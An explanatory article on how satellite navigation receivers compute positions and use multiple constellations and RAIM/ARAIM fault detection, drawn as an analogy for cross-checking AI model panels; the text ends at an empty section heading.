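# Redundant satellite navigation as a model for cross-checking AI components

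## How does a satellite navigation receiver work, and how can it fail?

Satellite navigation uses radio signals from satellites to find a position on or near the Earth. Four systems cover the whole globe: the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou. A receiver in a phone, ship or aircraft can use several of them at once, so one failing system should not stop or mislead it. Some designers of AI systems hope for similar protection when they put the same question to several models and compare the answers. In both cases, using several sources does not always protect against a bad one, even when it seems to.

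### From travel time to position

A navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and transmits a timed signal, which a receiver uses to work out when the signal left the satellite. The receiver notes the arrival time on its own clock, subtracts the departure time and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, to estimate its distance from the satellite. The signal from a GPS satellite directly overhead, 20,200 kilometres up, takes about 67 thousandths of a second to arrive.

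To use its distance from a satellite, a receiver must also know where the satellite is. Each satellite therefore broadcasts its ephemeris, the orbit data from which a receiver computes where the satellite was when the signal left. The exact moment matters because a GPS satellite travels at almost four kilometres per second and moves about 260 metres while its signal is on the way down. The broadcast also includes corrections for the satellite's clock. Even atomic clocks drift, and a clock error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) makes the measured distance wrong by 300 metres.

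The receiver's clock is far less accurate than the satellites' clocks. Phones use a cheap quartz oscillator that can gain or lose roughly a microsecond every second, so every distance the receiver measures is too long or too short by an unknown amount. Engineers call this measured distance to a satellite, with the clock error still in it, a pseudorange. The method still works because the receiver times all the signals with the same clock, so the clock error is the same in every pseudorange.

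A one-dimensional example shows how a receiver can correct for its own clock error. A straight road 100 kilometres long has a transmitter at each end, and a car is 40 kilometres from the western end. The car's clock is ten microseconds fast, which adds three kilometres to each measured distance, so the pseudoranges are 43 and 63 kilometres. They add up to 106 kilometres instead of 100. The clock error affects both equally, so each must be three kilometres too long, and the car must be 40 kilometres from the western end. The receiver needs two measurements because it has two unknowns, its position and its clock error.

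A receiver in the real world has three coordinates to find, and the clock error makes four unknowns. Each satellite supplies one equation:

pseudorange = distance from satellite to receiver + (speed of light × receiver clock error) + remaining errors

A receiver needs four satellites because its three position coordinates and its clock error make four unknowns, which take four equations to solve. With a perfect clock, three satellites would be enough, because three distances narrow the position down to two points, one of which is normally far out in space.

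The distance in this equation involves a square root, so receivers usually solve the system in steps. The software starts from a guessed position, computes the pseudoranges that position would produce, shifts the guess to shrink their differences from the measured ones, and repeats. Close to the solution the problem is approximately linear, and *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on error checking in aircraft receivers, writes it as y = Gx + n. The vector y holds the measurements, x holds the three coordinates and the clock error, and n is noise. The geometry matrix G has a row for each satellite, which depends on the direction the satellite's signal comes from. With more than four satellites, no position fits every equation exactly, so the standard method is to choose the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared misfits.

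In the road example, suppose a fault at the western transmitter adds six kilometres to its pseudorange. The car now has pseudoranges of 49 and 63 kilometres, which add up to 112. The same arithmetic gives a clock error of six kilometres and a position at kilometre 43, which is three kilometres off. The car can't detect the error because it has only as many measurements as unknowns, which leaves no extra measurement to check the answer against. To notice a fault, a receiver needs at least one more measurement than it has unknowns.

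If the same fault affects both transmitters, the pseudoranges are 49 and 69. The receiver still places the car correctly at kilometre 40, but the fault adds another 20 microseconds of error to its clock. A driver would never notice this, but it would be a problem for an operator who uses the receiver to keep time.

### From the control centre to the receiver

That calculation depends on orbit and clock data from the ground segment, the control centres and stations that support a constellation (all the satellites of one navigation system). Monitor stations at precisely surveyed sites receive the signals and solve the positioning problem in reverse, with the satellite's orbit and clock as the unknowns. A control centre turns the results into predictions, which ground antennas send up to the satellites for broadcast. *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026) listed 17 GPS monitor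 stations, four ground antennas and one master control station in Colorado, with an alternate in California.

The typical failure at this link is a wrong value in an upload. It can reach many satellites at once and cause a constellation-wide fault, in which a single cause makes two or more satellites of the same constellation wrong at the same time. *Advanced RAIM* defines a constellation by this dependence, as a system of satellites run by the same ground segment. Spare satellites in orbit do not protect against this kind of fault.

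The next link is the satellite, whose textbook failure is a clock run-off. The clock's error starts to grow while the broadcast corrections still describe its old behaviour, so the pseudorange error grows too. *Advanced RAIM* gives clock run-off as its best example of an independent satellite fault, since a run-off on one satellite does not make one on another more likely. When the satellite and ground segment both work properly, the remaining clock and orbit errors are small, with a standard deviation below a metre for GPS.

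Errors can also arise along the signal's path to the receiver. *No signal left behind* (European Space Agency, 2026) explains that the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere, can delay or disrupt signals, and that the Sun influences how badly. The delay differs between frequencies, so a receiver that measures on two frequencies can remove most of it. Nearer the ground, a signal that bounces off a building before reaching the antenna travels farther, which makes its pseudorange too long.

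Finally, the receiver's own software can be at fault. The original GPS signal numbers its weeks with a counter that returns to zero after 1,024 weeks. After a reset, receivers whose programmers did not allow for this have computed dates almost twenty years in the past, even though the satellites and ground segment were working properly.

### The four constellations

Each global constellation has a chain of this kind, run by a separate operator. GPS and Galileo are each designed to have 24 satellites and three spares, GLONASS at least 24 satellites, and BeiDou 35 (Wolny, 2026). Japan and India run smaller regional systems.

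The US Space Force operates GPS. It commits in *Space Segment* to keeping at least 24 satellites operational 95% of the time, and it has kept well over 24 operational for more than a decade. Mediate counted 32 in mid-April 2026, plus seven older ones outside the working constellation. The U.S. Department of War (2026) also reported 32 active satellites after another launch that month.

The European Commission manages and funds Galileo, ESA leads the design of its satellites and ground systems, and the EU Agency for the Space Programme provides the service, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026). Galileo is designed to have satellites in 24 main positions. One satellite left service in December 2025, and a replacement had filled its position by 1 February 2026, according to the European GNSS (global navigation satellite system) Service Centre's *GSAT0232 becomes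 part of the 24 nominal constellation; GSAT0205 is decommissioned* (2026). Two more satellites entered service in May and July 2026. ESA did not say how many satellites were working when it announced this, so the 24 main positions are the safest figure to use.

The Russian state runs GLONASS. It is a counterpart to GPS and follows the same positioning principles, according to ILRS, which coordinates laser distance measurements to satellites. GLONASS is designed to have 24 satellites, and that number is again a better guide to its size than any count of launches.

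BeiDou is the largest of the four. In March 2026 the China Satellite Navigation Office, which manages it, said it had 50 working satellites, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In April the office announced the retirement of seven satellites of the older BeiDou-2 generation, according to a customer notice from Swift Navigation (2026), a supplier of positioning corrections. If all seven were among the 50, about 43 remain.

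### Outages and misleading data

A failure in any of these chains can leave the receiver with no data, or with data that are plausible but wrong. For example, a satellite that stops transmitting causes a small outage, while one that keeps transmitting after its clock has drifted produces misleading data. An outage is easy to recognise because the position disappears, and the user turns to something else. Misleading data are harder to deal with because the display looks normal.

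People can deliberately block satellite navigation or make it give a false position. Jamming blocks it by drowning out the satellite signals with noise. This takes little power, since the signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, and SCPNT's *Multi-Constellation GNSS*, from a navigation research centre at Stanford, names the ease of jamming as one of GPS's main drawbacks. Spoofing produces a false position by imitating the signals. In *International Committee on GNSS (ICG)*, a United Nations briefing, Gadimova (2026) writes that interference can make satellite navigation "unavailable (jammed) or errant (spoofed)".

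Engineers measure these dangers separately, as availability and integrity. Availability is the share of time in which a system meets its stated performance. Integrity is the trust a user can place in an output, including a timely warning when the user should not rely on it. A system can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, GLONASS IAC's *Availability of GLONASS* calculates availability as the percentage of time in which the satellites above the horizon are spread widely enough for a good fix. Because this figure is based on geometry, a satellite in the right place with a bad clock improves it as much as a sound one does, at least until someone removes that satellite from the list of those counted.

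Newer GPS satellites already transmit a civil signal called L5, but the operators are marking it as unhealthy until they can monitor its integrity. Mediate describes their plan, which starts with evaluating networks and systems that could monitor the signal and then building that monitoring into the control segment.

*Advanced RAIM* sets out the requirements for LPV-200, a type of landing approach in which satellite guidance brings an aircraft down to about 200 feet above the runway before the pilot has to see it. The alert limits, the largest errors the procedure tolerates, are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. The probability that the error exceeds a limit and no alert follows within six seconds must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million. Nobody on board can observe the true error, so the receiver computes a protection level, a bound that the error should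 exceed only with that probability. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the crew may not use the guidance, which reduces availability but preserves integrity.

The standards also limit the probability that guidance drops out partway through an approach, a property called continuity, to 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. An approach of two and a half minutes contains ten such intervals, so the allowance for a sudden loss of guidance is about 400 times the allowance for misleading guidance. The difference makes sense because a pilot who loses guidance can climb away and try again, while one with false guidance has no reason to.

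### The same distinction in AI systems

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a language model or an image recogniser. It can also fail in both ways. A language model that returns an error message has had an outage, and its user can try again or ask someone else. If it fluently gives the wrong drug dose, it has produced misleading data, and the user may not be able to tell from the wording.

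A panel is a set of learned components that answer the same question so that their answers can be compared or voted on. For example, three models might read the same invoice, and the system might accept a total only if two of them agree. A panel resembles a receiver that has more satellites than it needs, and it is appealing for the same reason, because a single wrong answer should stand out from the others.

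Whether it stands out depends on shared causes, which are single events or dependencies that can make several supposedly separate sources wrong together. One example is the upload that reaches a whole constellation. In a panel of models, a shared cause could be an error in their common training data or a forged invoice that all three read.

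## What does a receiver gain from using several constellations?

A second constellation gives a receiver more measurements, but it also adds an unknown. Galileo satellites run on Galileo time and GPS satellites on GPS time, and the two differ slightly. The receiver's clock therefore has one error against GPS time and another against Galileo time, and the pseudorange equation comes in two versions:

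GPS pseudorange = distance + (speed of light × receiver clock error against GPS time) + remaining errors

Galileo pseudorange = distance + (speed of light × receiver clock error against Galileo time) + remaining errors

Both equations share the receiver's three coordinates, and each constellation adds one clock unknown, so two constellations give five unknowns. El-Mowafy (2013), in *ARAIM for Vertical Guidance Using GPS and BeiDou*, writes this as y = Gx + n, where G has a clock column for each constellation. A satellite's row has a one in its own constellation's clock column and a zero in the other. Borio and Gioia (2016), in *Galileo*, keep a single receiver clock error and use the difference between the two time scales as the fifth unknown, which gives the same position.

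A receiver can use surplus measurements, those beyond the number of unknowns, to check the others. Eight GPS satellites leave 8 − 4 = 4 surplus measurements, and adding eight Galileo satellites raises the surplus to 16 − 5 = 11. The Galileo satellites add only seven because one measurement is needed to find the new clock offset. A constellation with a single satellite in view therefore adds nothing to the surplus. Three GPS and two Galileo satellites are together enough to find a position, though neither group would be enough alone.

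### Aligning coordinates and clocks

Each operator publishes its orbits in its own reference frame, a definition of where the Earth's centre and axes lie. GPS uses WGS84, Galileo GTRF, GLONASS PZ-90 and BeiDou CGCS2000. El-Mowafy (2016), in *Pilot Evaluation of Integrating GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou with GPS in ARAIM*, writes that all four agree with an international frame to within a few centimetres, so most receivers can ignore the differences. But for precise work, Caporali and Zurutuza insist on a single frame for all the orbits. They solved for one clock offset per constellation with 2020 data from 19 stations.

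Each constellation keeps its own system time, which its operator calculates from a group of atomic clocks and steers towards UTC, the international time standard. According to the blog post *Galileo GST-UTC anomaly* (2023), the specifications allow Galileo time to be 50 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) from UTC, BeiDou time 100 nanoseconds, GPS time one microsecond and GLONASS time one millisecond. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a difference of 50 nanoseconds between GPS and Galileo time could cause up to 15 metres of error, according to ESA's *Galileo and GPS ‘synchronise watches’* (2013).

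Operators usually keep GPS and Galileo time within a few nanoseconds of UTC, but GLONASS time used to be much further off. Bogdanov, Druzhin and colleagues (2015), in *System time synchronization for GNSS interoperability*, report that until August 2014 GLONASS time was about 400 nanoseconds from the Russian version of UTC. Light travels 120 metres in that time. The operators then shifted GLONASS time by three nanoseconds a day, slowly enough to keep the satellites synchronised, and brought it within 30 nanoseconds by the end of the year.

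Galileo and GLONASS satellites also broadcast the difference between their own system time and GPS time. A receiver that uses this value has one unknown fewer, so three GPS satellites and one Galileo satellite are enough for a position. Melman, Crosta and colleagues (2019), in *Use of current broadcast time-offsets for multi-constellation users in harsh environments*, compared using the broadcast offset with having the receiver estimate it, on live GPS and Galileo signals that included drives through built-up areas. The broadcast offset gave better positions with fewer than eight satellites in view and made little or no difference with more than ten.

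The broadcast offset can't include delays inside the receiver. Defraigne (2019) puts these at up to 10 nanoseconds, or three metres, when a receiver uses one pair of frequencies for GPS and another for Galileo. A receiver that estimates the offset from its own measurements includes these delays automatically.

### When the offset is wrong

On the 100-kilometre road from the previous section, suppose the western transmitter uses GPS time and the eastern one Galileo time. The difference between the two time scales makes the eastern pseudorange 15 metres too long, but the receiver uses a broadcast offset of zero. It splits the 15 metres between its two unknowns, so it places the car 7.5 metres too far west and gets its clock correction wrong by 25 nanoseconds.

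Defraigne, Pinat and Bertrand (2021), in *Impact of Galileo-to-GPS-Time-Offset accuracy on multi-GNSS positioning and timing*, gave two receivers in Belgium Galileo-to-GPS time offsets that were wrong by up to 20 nanoseconds and measured the effect. Under an open sky, the largest offset error raised a Xiaomi phone's typical position error from about four metres to at most six. It raised the error of a high-precision station by up to 150%, and by much more when the researchers masked part of the sky. The phone was less affected because its pseudoranges already had four to six metres of noise, about as much as the 20 nanoseconds added. The researchers therefore recommend that phones use a known offset and that high-precision receivers estimate it.

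In late August 2023, Galileo time drifted about 18 nanoseconds from GPS time. The broadcast offset between them followed the drift, so receivers that used it had the right correction. Any receiver that assumed the two times were equal would have had Galileo pseudoranges more than five metres out. *Galileo GST-UTC anomaly* reports that the satellites were broadcasting the rate of change of the difference between Galileo time and UTC with the wrong sign, a bug that is easy to miss because the difference is normally close to zero.

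In January 2016, GPS satellites broadcast a wrong offset from UTC. *Time Divergence in Multi constellation GNSS* (Drosinos, 2022) reports that the error came from 15 satellites, half of those available, and put many thousands of GPS clocks out by about 13 microseconds. EGNOS, a European service that supplements GPS, stayed correctly synchronised to UTC, according to the European GNSS Agency's *EGNOS protects GNSS timing*. An ordinary GPS position doesn't depend on the UTC offset, but the error could have affected receivers that subtract two constellations' UTC offsets to find the difference between their times. Melman and colleagues tested this method and found it workable. With the faulty GPS value, it would have shifted one constellation's pseudoranges by 3.9 kilometres relative to the other's.

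Estimating the offset avoids this danger. If all Galileo clocks are wrong by the same amount, the error goes into Galileo's own clock offset and the position stays correct. But the receiver then has two versions of the time and can't determine from these measurements which is right.

### Why streets and valleys leave too few satellites

Extra satellites help less if they are all in the same part of the sky. If both transmitters on the road stood at its western end, the car's pseudoranges would both be 43 kilometres. The car could be at kilometre 40 with a clock error worth three kilometres, or at kilometre 35 with one worth eight, and the receiver could not distinguish the two cases. Satellites bunched overhead cause a similar problem, because a change in the receiver's height then has almost the same effect on the pseudoranges as a change in its clock error.

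Engineers summarise satellite geometry with the position dilution of precision (PDOP), which is roughly the ratio of position error to pseudorange error. With a PDOP of 2, one metre of typical pseudorange error becomes about two metres of position error. *Quantitative Validation of a GNSS Campaign Planning Model for Kinematic Surveys* (2026) explains that PDOP falls as satellites become more numerous and more evenly spread. In measurements from 2017, *Tightly-Coupled Integration of Multi-GNSS Single-Frequency RTK and MEMS-IMU for Enhanced Positioning Performance* found an average of 7.7 GPS satellites and a PDOP of 2.14. Adding BeiDou brought these to 19.2 and 1.42, and then adding GLONASS brought them to 26.3 and 1.17, so the third constellation improved the geometry less than the second.

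Tall buildings block some satellites and leave the rest poorly placed for working out a position. *Position and Attitude Determination in Urban Canyon with Tightly Coupled Sensor Fusion* describes a 2023 car test in which 30-metre buildings, 15 metres from the road, blocked all satellites except those more than 60 degrees above the horizon. That left about 13% of the sky, all of it overhead, and at times the car had only two to five satellites. A mountain valley has the same effect, since a ridge one kilometre away and one kilometre high hides everything behind it below 45 degrees.

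The direction of the street affects how many satellites are in view too. Alghisi and Biagi (2023), in *Positioning with GNSS and 5G*, simulated 288 moments of a day in Milan. Between tall buildings, fewer than four satellites were in view at 61 of those moments in an east–west street and at 172 in a north–south street. One likely reason is that the satellites' orbits don't pass over the poles, which leaves part of the northern sky empty.

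More constellations make it more likely that enough satellites are in the visible strip of sky. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Precise positioning with current multi-constellation Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, using 100 days of real data and ignoring every satellite less than 40 degrees above the horizon. They used precise point positioning, a slower method that uses very accurate orbit and clock data to reach centimetre accuracy. After 30 minutes, positions from GPS alone were still wrong by about 17 to 24 centimetres in each direction, while positions from the four constellations together were within a few centimetres.

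### Measured gains

The clearest gain is in availability. Borio and Gioia recorded more than two hours of data with a high-precision Javad receiver in a car park between three tall buildings at Ispra, Italy. GPS alone gave a position 95% of the time, and GPS with Galileo gave one almost always. Adding Galileo also raised the share of time in which their software classed the position as reliable from 43% to 78%.

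For aircraft, El-Mowafy used March 2015 data from three stations with the same model of Trimble receiver. The table gives the percentage of time that the protection level met the requirement for LPV-200, the landing approach with a vertical alert limit of 35 metres.

| Constellations | Western Australia | Switzerland | Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 74.5 | 85.2 | 83.2 |
| GPS + Galileo | 89.6 | 99.2 | 87.7 |
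| GPS + BeiDou | 100 | 100 | 90.9 |
| GPS + GLONASS | 99.6 | 100 | 98.7 |
| All four | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The data included only four Galileo satellites and 14 BeiDou satellites, with many of the BeiDou ones over Asia and the Pacific, so both systems would probably help more today. The percentages also depend on fault probabilities that El-Mowafy had to assume, such as one in 10,000 for a constellation-wide fault. If one of the systems is less reliable than assumed, the table makes it look more useful than it is.

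Gains in accuracy are less consistent. *Analysis of Post-Processed Pseudorange-Based Point Positioning with Different Data Sources* (2024) cites earlier work in which adding four Galileo satellites to GPS improved ordinary positions by 2% horizontally and 10% vertically. In *A Method for Enhancing the Positioning Performance of PPP-B2b by Integrating Galileo* (2026), Shang, Liu and colleagues added Galileo to GPS and BeiDou at 94 stations in China, which cut the time precise point positioning took to settle by 13 to 17% horizontally and 18 to 20% vertically.

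Phones already rely heavily on several constellations. Palathinkal, Nabil and colleagues (2026) collected about 20 hours of data with four Android models in five US locations for *Evaluating Smartphone GNSS Accuracy for Geofenced 6 GHz Operations*. In the median fix, BeiDou and GLONASS supplied 43% of the satellites. US rules bar a planned class of wireless devices from using either constellation to stay out of protected zones. The researchers did not measure how much accuracy those devices would lose as a result.

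Tall buildings still reduced accuracy when phones used several constellations. On drives through San Diego, the median error, as estimated by the phones themselves, was 10.3 metres downtown and 4.2 metres in a more suburban area. These estimates also draw on Wi-Fi and mobile networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the satellites.

Adding satellites can make a position less accurate. *Positioning Buried Utilities in Difficult Environments* found that combining constellations improved availability between buildings but could reduce accuracy. El-Mowafy describes a similar result from 2011, in which GPS with GLONASS was less accurate than GPS alone. Later work with a better model of GLONASS errors found some improvement. The weighting of measurements matters because a receiver that gives noisy ones too much weight calculates a less accurate position.

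### Extra satellites can also be wrong

Having more satellites doesn't show that any of their signals are accurate. In Borio and Gioia's car park test, adding Galileo without any error checks left the average horizontal error at 12.1 metres, the same as with GPS alone. At some moments it made the position worse, because the buildings distorted Galileo signals too. When the software also found and removed bad measurements, the average error fell to 7.1 metres with GPS alone and 3.7 metres with both.

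The road example shows why the checks are necessary. A six-kilometre fault at the western transmitter moved the car's calculated position by three kilometres. If a second, healthy transmitter stands beside it, the western pseudoranges are 49 and 43 kilometres. The least-squares calculation weights them equally and effectively uses their average, 46 kilometres, so the position is still wrong by 1.5 kilometres. The receiver can now detect the fault from the six-kilometre disagreement, but only if it tests for it.

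The satellites' own health flags can't replace such a test. During a Galileo outage in July 2019, combined GPS and Galileo positions were wrong by about 500 metres or more, according to GPS World's *Why Galileo experienced a week long service outage*. Every Galileo satellite in view was still broadcasting that it was healthy, except one that had long been out of use.

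## How does a receiver notice that one source is wrong?

A satellite's own health flag can be wrong, as happened in the Galileo outage of July 2019, but a receiver can check whether its measurements agree with one another. In aviation, this check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. *Sensitivity of advanced RAIM performance to mischaracterizations in integrity support message values* (Lee, Bian and colleagues, 2021) dates the idea to 1986, when the United States was still building GPS. In a September 2026 briefing titled *Advanced RAIM*, Gerhard Berz of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, describes RAIM as essential to most air transport today.

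### Residuals and the alarm threshold

RAIM starts from the least-squares position. For each satellite, the receiver calculates the pseudorange expected at that position and subtracts it from the measured one to get the residual.

In the road example with a faulty and a healthy western transmitter, the pseudoranges are 49, 43 and 63 kilometres, and least squares puts the car at kilometre 41.5 instead of 40, with a clock error worth 4.5 kilometres. With those values, both western pseudoranges should be 46 kilometres and the eastern one 63, so the residuals are +3, −3 and 0 kilometres.

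Real measurements never agree perfectly, so the receiver needs a limit on how much disagreement to accept. It divides each residual by the standard deviation it expects for that satellite, squares the results and adds them up. If every satellite is healthy and the errors follow a normal distribution, the sum follows a chi-square distribution, whose average equals the number of surplus measurements. With eight GPS satellites, the average is four and the sum exceeds 28.5 about once in 100,000 times. A designer who can accept that rate of false alarms sets the limit at 28.5.

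Such a threshold often misses small faults. If the expected standard deviation is one metre for each satellite, a five-metre fault on one of them goes undetected at least half the time. A lower threshold would catch more faults, but it would also interrupt more approaches when nothing is wrong.

The residuals can be zero even when the position is wrong. Suppose both western transmitters are healthy and the eastern one's pseudorange is six kilometres too long, so the pseudoranges are 43, 43 and 69. A position at kilometre 37 with a clock error worth six kilometres fits all three exactly, but the car is actually at kilometre 40. The receiver cannot detect the error because it has no second eastern transmitter to compare with the first. RAIM therefore needs enough surplus satellites, and they must be in the right parts of the sky.

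### Five satellites to detect a fault, six to exclude it

To detect a fault, a receiver needs one more measurement than it has unknowns, so with GPS alone it needs five satellites. But with only five, the receiver can't identify the faulty one, because the measurements from any four fit perfectly whether or not the faulty satellite is among them.

With six satellites, a receiver can find the faulty one by leaving out each in turn. The remaining five agree when the faulty satellite is left out and normally disagree otherwise. The receiver can then drop the faulty satellite and carry on, which engineers call exclusion. Using two constellations adds a clock unknown, so the receiver needs six satellites to detect a fault and seven to exclude it.

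Adding a third western transmitter on the road illustrates the same point. The western pseudoranges are now 49, 43 and 43 kilometres. If the receiver leaves out the 49-kilometre reading, the rest agree exactly. If it leaves out one of the 43-kilometre readings instead, the two remaining western readings are still six kilometres apart.

### Comparing positions

Residuals measure disagreement between pseudoranges, but a pilot cares about errors in position. Solution separation tests for these directly. The receiver calculates its position from all satellites. Then, for each fault it needs to guard against, it recalculates its position without the satellites that fault would affect and compares the two results.

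Using all four transmitters on the road, the receiver puts the car at kilometre 41. Removing the faulty transmitter shifts this estimate the most, to kilometre 40, while removing either healthy western one shifts it only to 41.5. The receiver can't make this comparison for the eastern transmitter, because the western ones alone don't give a position.

Healthy positions also differ a little because of noise, so each comparison has its own threshold. The expected spread follows from a simple relation:

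variance of the difference = variance of the position without the suspects − variance of the full position

The threshold is a multiple of the square root of that variance. The multiple grows with the number of comparisons, since each one is another chance of a false alarm. For a landing approach, the reference calculation of a joint US–EU group, the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), allows a false-alarm probability of 3.9 in a million for the vertical tests. This gives a threshold of about 4.6 standard deviations with one comparison and about 5.5 with a hundred, so a receiver that guards against more faults has to tolerate larger differences in each test.

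The two methods are closely related because a difference between positions, divided by its standard deviation, is never larger than the square root of the chi-square sum. Blanch and Walter, in *Efficient Monitoring of Constellation Clock Offset Faults in Advanced RAIM*, add that when the receiver computes a least-squares position from all satellites, solution separation misses the fewest faults for a given rate of false alarms.

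### When two sources disagree

The smallest possible case has two sources that measure the same height:

Source A reads 30 m and source B reads 0 m.

Suppose source A reads 30 metres and source B reads 0 metres for the same quantity. If each is normally accurate to a metre or two, at least one of them is wrong, but the two readings alone can't show which. Averaging them gives 15 metres, which is 15 metres off if either source is right. A third source that reads 1 metre would suggest that A is faulty, unless the third source and B share a fault.

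Without a third source, the receiver has to rely on prior information about the two it has. Suppose source A has a 1 in 100 million chance of being faulty, source B has a 2 in 10,000 chance, and either fault is equally likely to produce a 30-metre gap between them. B is then 20,000 times as likely as A to be the faulty one, so the receiver keeps A. This choice depends entirely on the two probabilities, so if they are wrong, the same calculation may lead the receiver to discard the good source and keep the bad one.

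These are the draft default probabilities for constellation-wide faults in GPS and Galileo. Advanced RAIM, or ARAIM, builds such values into the test.

### The integrity support message

Classical RAIM uses GPS alone and makes fixed assumptions about how GPS fails, including that at most one satellite is faulty at a time. That assumption becomes harder to defend as receivers add satellites from operators with shorter records, and Berz warns that it is not correct to use the new constellations with "old RAIM".

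ARAIM replaces the fixed assumptions with the integrity support message, which gives, for each constellation, the size of a satellite's normal orbit and clock errors, a limit on its constant bias, and the probability of a fault on one satellite or across the constellation. The receiver also holds default values. In *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022) expect these to remain valid even if no message arrives.

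The message can't warn of a fault in progress. Lee and colleagues suggest that monthly updates could be enough for landing approaches, and yearly or less frequent ones for horizontal navigation. A separate body for each constellation will calculate the message's numbers from ground data, and that constellation's satellites will broadcast them. According to ESA, every Galileo satellite will carry the message for the whole constellation.

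### How likely is a fault?

Counting faults requires an exact definition of a fault. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) defines a satellite as faulty when its ranging error, for the worst-placed user, exceeds a set multiple of its stated standard deviation. The probability that a satellite is faulty at a given moment is the rate at which faults begin multiplied by their average duration.

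Blanch and Walter list these draft defaults for horizontal navigation. The GPS standard deviation is the value they used in their simulations.

| | GPS | Galileo |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given satellite is faulty | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Probability of a constellation-wide fault | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Standard deviation of orbit and clock error | 2.4 m | 6 m |

The Galileo value for constellation-wide faults amounts to about an hour and three quarters per year, and the GPS value to one hour in about 11,400 years. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the operational data so far cannot confirm such a small value. The GPS value rests on a commitment by the GPS operator and on a record that, by their account, contains no constellation-wide fault. Thirty years without a fault would show with 95% confidence only that such faults begin less often than about once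 in 90,000 hours. The default GPS rate is more than a thousand times lower.

The record also depends on what counts as a fault. In 2002, a wrong ionospheric correction caused errors of up to 16 metres on several GPS satellites for single-frequency receivers. Receivers that measure the delay on two frequencies don't need that correction.

The definition of a fault also depends on the stated standard deviation. Walter and colleagues choose the multiple of it so that a normally distributed error would exceed the limit about as often as faults are supposed to occur. With the values in the table, the limit is about 11 metres for GPS and 25 metres for Galileo, so a Galileo satellite with an error of 20 metres would not count as faulty.

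Walter and colleagues would let receivers set the probability of a GPS-wide fault to zero for horizontal navigation. Aircraft have used RAIM on that assumption for over 20 years, and US rules accept similarity to a proven system when the consequence of a failure is "major". Misleading guidance on a precision approach is classed as "hazardous", which is more serious and requires a detailed safety analysis. They therefore reject a zero probability for any constellation when the receiver gives vertical guidance. When horizontal service begins, they would allow it only for GPS.

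### The list of fault combinations

Faults can occur together, so the receiver considers combinations of them. With eight GPS and eight Galileo satellites, any satellite or either whole constellation can be faulty. That makes 18 possible faults and 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations, including the one with no faults.

Nearly all of these fault combinations are too unlikely to need a test. The probability that three particular GPS satellites fail independently at the same moment is 1 in 10¹⁵. The receiver adds combinations to its test list, starting with single faults, until the total probability of the untested combinations is below a set limit. In the joint group's settings for landing approaches, that limit is 8 in 100 million. The receiver then subtracts the total probability of the untested combinations from the allowed risk.

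Blanch and colleagues describe a shorter recipe for the default values. For eight GPS and eight Galileo satellites, it gives:

- 16 faults on a single satellite
- one Galileo-wide fault
- 64 pairs with one faulty satellite from each constellation
- up to eight combinations of a Galileo-wide fault with one faulty GPS satellite

That is at most 89 combinations, in line with their estimate of about 100. They treat two faulty satellites in the same constellation as part of its constellation-wide fault, since neither affects a position calculated without that constellation.

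Some combinations of failures, such as both constellations failing at once, leave too few satellites to compute a position, so the receiver can't test for them. At the default values, the probability of both constellations failing is 1 in 100 million times 2 in 10,000, or 2 in a trillion, and the receiver accepts that risk. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent.

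The receiver next runs the solution separation tests for the combinations on its list. The joint group also recommends the chi-square test as a safeguard against faults that are not on the list. If the chi-square sum is too large but every solution separation test passes, the fault is probably not on the list. The receiver then has no valid error bound and must not try to exclude a satellite.

If a solution separation test fails, the receiver can look for a smaller set of satellites that agree. Lee and colleagues explain that horizontal navigation needs this exclusion step because a flight depends on that navigation for hours, while an approach is short enough to do without exclusion. Exclusion has a drawback even before anything fails, because the receiver has to divide its allowed risk among the sets it might end up using, and each of those sets has fewer satellites.

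### The protection level and the alert limit

A fault may be just too small to trigger the tests, so ARAIM calculates how large the position error could be if such a fault were present. For a given fault, the position calculated without the suspect satellites is affected only by ordinary noise. If the test passes, the full position differs from this one by no more than the test threshold. The error of the full position is therefore at most the threshold plus the error of the position without the suspect satellites.

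The protection level is the value at which all these possibilities together use up the allowed risk:

chance of exceeding the level with no fault + sum over the listed faults of (probability of the fault × chance of exceeding the level despite passing the test) = allowed risk

For each listed fault, the second probability is at most Q((PL − T − b) / σ), where PL is the protection level, T is the test threshold, b is an allowance for constant biases, and σ is the standard deviation of the position calculated without the suspect satellites. Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The receiver adjusts PL until the two sides match to within five centimetres. The joint group allows a total risk of 1 in 10 million per approach, half the limit in the landing standard, and assigns 98% of it to vertical error.

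Suppose the vertical standard deviation is 1.5 metres with all satellites and 3 metres with GPS alone. The difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of 2.6 metres, so a threshold of 5.5 standard deviations is 14.3 metres. If the receiver assigns a risk of 5 in 100 million to a Galileo-wide fault, which has a probability of 2 in 10,000, it must add about 3.5 standard deviations of the GPS position, or 10.4 metres. Leaving out the biases, the protection level is the sum of the two, about 25 metres.

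This is below the 35-metre vertical alert limit for LPV-200, so the approach may go ahead. The limit is 50 metres for LPV-250, a less demanding approach. LPV-200 also requires the test thresholds for the more likely faults to stay within 15 metres, which the example narrowly meets.

Now suppose some GPS satellites drop below the horizon and the standard deviation of the GPS-only position error rises to five metres. Even if the position computed from all satellites is as accurate as before, the protection level rises to about 44 metres. The receiver has to decline the approach, although nothing has failed and all its measurements may agree.

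### Why the less trusted constellation limits performance

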